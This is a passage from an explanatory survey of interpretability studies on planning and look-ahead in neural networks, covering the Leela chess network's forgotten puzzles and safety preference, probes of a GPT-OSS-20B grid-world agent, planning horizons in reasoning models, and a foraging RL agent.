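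In some five-move puzzles, L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move. Cruz suggests that it responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether at the start of the line or later. A mechanism that works at several points in a line looks more general than a memorised response to the current position, though Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

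Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore represents both continuations, and each supports its own first move. This is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves strengthens the other even if the network processes the two lines separately. L12H12 does appear to process each line separately.

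### Puzzles solved before the last layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't see what happens to its look-ahead when it plays the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies those failures in the same network.

They used a version of the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the part of the network that normally produces the move probabilities. To check that the moves chosen at earlier layers were meaningful, they had the policies from different layers play each other. The ratings below come from games in which each policy always played its most probable move.

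| Network stopped after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The steep rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 brings back information about later moves. Other heads and the feed-forward network also act in that layer, so the rise may have several causes.

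The full network solves 88.6% of an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it fails, an earlier layer gives the correct solution but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed. They also required the full network to find all the player's later moves once the first had been played, to ensure that it was capable of finding the winning idea.

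In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those take the player only two moves.

One explanation would be that look-ahead fails in these positions and an earlier layer hits on the right move by luck. With so many layers to choose from, some lucky hits are likely. But 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved after the attention step of the last layer, which leaves only one feed-forward step in which to lose the solution. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the three kinds of test from the 2024 study:

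- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, after which the first move's target took over.
- Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this one weight mattered more than the other 4,095 combined.
- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

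A further test linked look-ahead more directly to the lost solutions. It used the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the key weight dropped the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead had helped to rank it first.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. The overall pattern supports this, but look-ahead could still be failing in a minority of these puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the correct move's lower starting probability. The probes were also 11 points less accurate, partly because these positions are harder to read, since probes on a random network did worse on them too.

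### A learned preference for safe play

The quiet replacement moves suggested that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, the researchers used scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, for concepts such as the safety of the king and the threats against each side. If πₗ(m) is the probability that the policy at layer l gives to move m, its preference for concept c is

Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

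If a policy gives a 70% probability to a move that raises the king's safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its score is the weighted average, 7 − 6 = +1. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, until all four preferences were about equal.

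The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. Using positions from ordinary play, they calculated the direction in activation space that would most increase the final policy's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and subtracted a multiple of it after layer 13. At the best steering strength, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the ordinary set, it solved 519 puzzles that it had missed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved. Subtracting random directions in the same way had much less effect.

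This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to restore. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so an edit that makes the network more aggressive would help with puzzles in general. Some of the 71.7% may therefore come from this added aggression rather than from removing whatever had displaced the solution. The edit is also large, at half the average length of the activations it changes. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference.

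The training objective would have rewarded the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles rather than the quiet ones. Leela learns to imitate a search, and on these puzzles the training search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. But positions like these had probably never come up in training. Safe play is sensible in most positions, and the network seems to have carried it over to exceptional ones.

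This resembles goal misgeneralisation, since a correct training signal produced a habit that fails in unfamiliar cases. The example is less clear than the mouse, because a tendency to choose quiet moves in certain positions falls short of competently pursuing a different goal. There is also a parallel with the actor and critic in CoinRun, although in Leela the part that estimates the outcome is usually right when the part that chooses the move is wrong. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the chosen move.

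### Why a planner doesn't settle the action

An example with invented numbers shows how look-ahead can affect a network's output without deciding its move. Suppose that, with look-ahead, a sacrifice scores 3 and a quiet move scores 2, which gives the sacrifice a probability of 73%. If the last layer adds 2 to the quiet move because it is safe, the sacrifice drops to 27%. Removing the look-ahead might then lower the sacrifice's score from 3 to 1 and its probability to 5%. An ablation would show that look-ahead affects the output, but the network would play the quiet move with or without it.

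Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires plans to influence what an agent does. Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles meets this requirement only in a weak sense, because it changes the move probabilities but not which move is most probable. Someone who knew that the look-ahead mechanism favoured winning lines would wrongly predict a sacrifice in these positions.

If an agent's plan and its habits favour the same move, either is enough to predict it. Knowing about the planner helps only when the two favour different moves, and then the prediction also depends on how strongly each influences the agent. Researchers therefore have to measure how often the agent follows its plan in unusual situations. Edits to the Sokoban agent's box plan showed that the agent usually follows it, at least in ordinary play.

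The policy after layer 13 is almost 600 rating points weaker, so removing the last layer wouldn't fix Leela. With enough search, the full engine can usually solve the forgotten puzzles, although the last layer's preference makes this take longer. Sandmann and colleagues argue that a language model trained to reason would get less correction of this kind. Its training reinforces sampled chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, so a solution that the model almost never samples is almost never reinforced. They have not tested this in a language model.

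### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as it moves through a grid towards a goal square. The model receives the whole grid as text, writes out its reasoning and chooses one step at a time. The researchers varied the grid's size from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and its walls from none to a maze without loops. They counted a step as correct if it lay on a shortest path.

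The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's incorrect steps led towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agents in Keys and Chests also collected keys they didn't need, but their training had rewarded opening chests with keys, whereas the researchers prompted this model to reach the goal.

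To find out what the model represents, the researchers recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, just before and just after the written reasoning. They trained probes to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square was open, a wall, the model's position or the goal. At layer 15, before the reasoning, a small nonlinear network was right for about 70–75% of squares. A linear probe was right for only 39.1%, so the activations encode what the squares contain in a form that a linear probe can't read well.

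The resulting map is blurred, as the probe often marked several squares around the true position of the agent or goal. Its best single guess was still less than two squares away on average, even in the largest grids. The probe was less reliable for walls. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes should be correct steps on that map. To test this, the researchers calculated the best steps for each decoded map and compared them with the steps the model took.

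| Grid | Steps correct for the real grid | Steps correct for the decoded map | Wrong steps that were correct for the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| No walls, all sizes | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| Maze without loops, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong steps were correct for the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these matches must be coincidences, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. In every row of the table, the real grid accounts for the model's steps at least slightly better than the decoded map does. The maps accounted for more steps when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and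 goal, but a looser criterion would do that anyway.

They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten steps all at once. The best version predicted the first step correctly in 41.5% of runs from activations before the reasoning, and in 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five or more steps, the decoder did better with the earlier activations, but it got all of the first five steps right in only 7.3% of runs.

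Random guessing would get five steps right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route, though not necessarily a plan. If they encoded only that the goal was up and to the right, a decoder choosing between those two directions at random could get five steps right about 3% of the time in an open grid. The test set also had only 300 runs, so 7.3% is about 22 runs.

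The researchers interpret the change during reasoning as a shift from the general layout and longer routes towards the next action. The evidence that the model uses the decoded information is weak. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect on the model's choice. Patching changed the choice only when it covered all the layers at once, and only at the grid text or immediately before the action. The Sokoban researchers, by contrast, could redirect their agents by editing the activations that their probes read.

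### Short horizons in written reasoning

While the grid study compared activations before and after the reasoning, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tracked activations throughout it. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the experiment's 12 tasks. For each layer, they trained small adapters to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens (pieces of text) and the total length of the reasoning. Predictions of the answer were best between the middle and the end of the network, so most of their results come from layer 48 of 64 in the large model and layer 21 of 28 in the small one.

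The result is clearest in a task where the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models worked through the list in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the adapter assigned the correct answer a probability of only 51%. After the last digit, this rose to 97% for the small model and 94% for the large one. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer likewise became predictable only once the model had found a complete path or loop in its written reasoning.

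On general-knowledge questions, the adapters could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but these early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer, formed without working out a solution.

A hidden state that doesn't contain the answer could still contain a plan for finding it, such as "count each digit in turn". Predictions of later tokens are more relevant to whether it contains a plan. With five guesses allowed, the small model's adapters were right more than half the time for the next two tokens, but less accurate after that. They could predict further ahead in the counting and loop tasks, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Predicting exact words is a strict test, though, since a model's next three steps could be determined before their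 wording is. The adapters also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except in tasks where it depends mainly on the length of the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly support the next few steps and don't hold a precise plan for the whole solution. The grid results are broadly consistent with this, since the next action was much easier to decode than a longer route. The two sets of findings differ slightly on timing, because longer routes in the grid were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it. That might be because the model has just read the grid, whose layout already limits the sensible routes.

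The agent as a whole may be able to plan further ahead than the short horizon in its hidden states suggests. A language model can write down an intermediate result and read it again when it produces the next token, much as the Sokoban network passes its map from one tick to the next, so the plan could be in the text. Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do more in a single pass.

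### Future positions in a foraging agent

Leela and GPT-OSS-20B receive the whole board or grid at every step. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent that can't see most of its surroundings. In their game, ForageWorld, the agent searches for food and water and avoids predators in a world of 96×96 squares, but sees only a 9×11 window. They trained a recurrent network with PPO and gave it no model of the world. In some experiments, the network also had to estimate its position relative to its starting point.

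In each new world, the agent first explored in widening loops, then began to return directly to food patches it had found. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict its past and future positions from the network's 512 hidden values. In a later summary with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the decoders could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they call a strong indicator of planning.

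The decoding doesn't rule out a simple heuristic, though. An agent walking towards a food patch it has chosen will be near that patch later, so its future position can be predictable even if it hasn't planned a route. It also spends about a quarter of its steps asleep and unable to move, which makes its position easier to predict. A stricter test would use a remembered patch behind a lake that the agent has already explored but can no longer see. If the hidden state contains a route, the decoded positions should bend around the lake before the agent reaches it. If it contains only a destination, they should run straight across.
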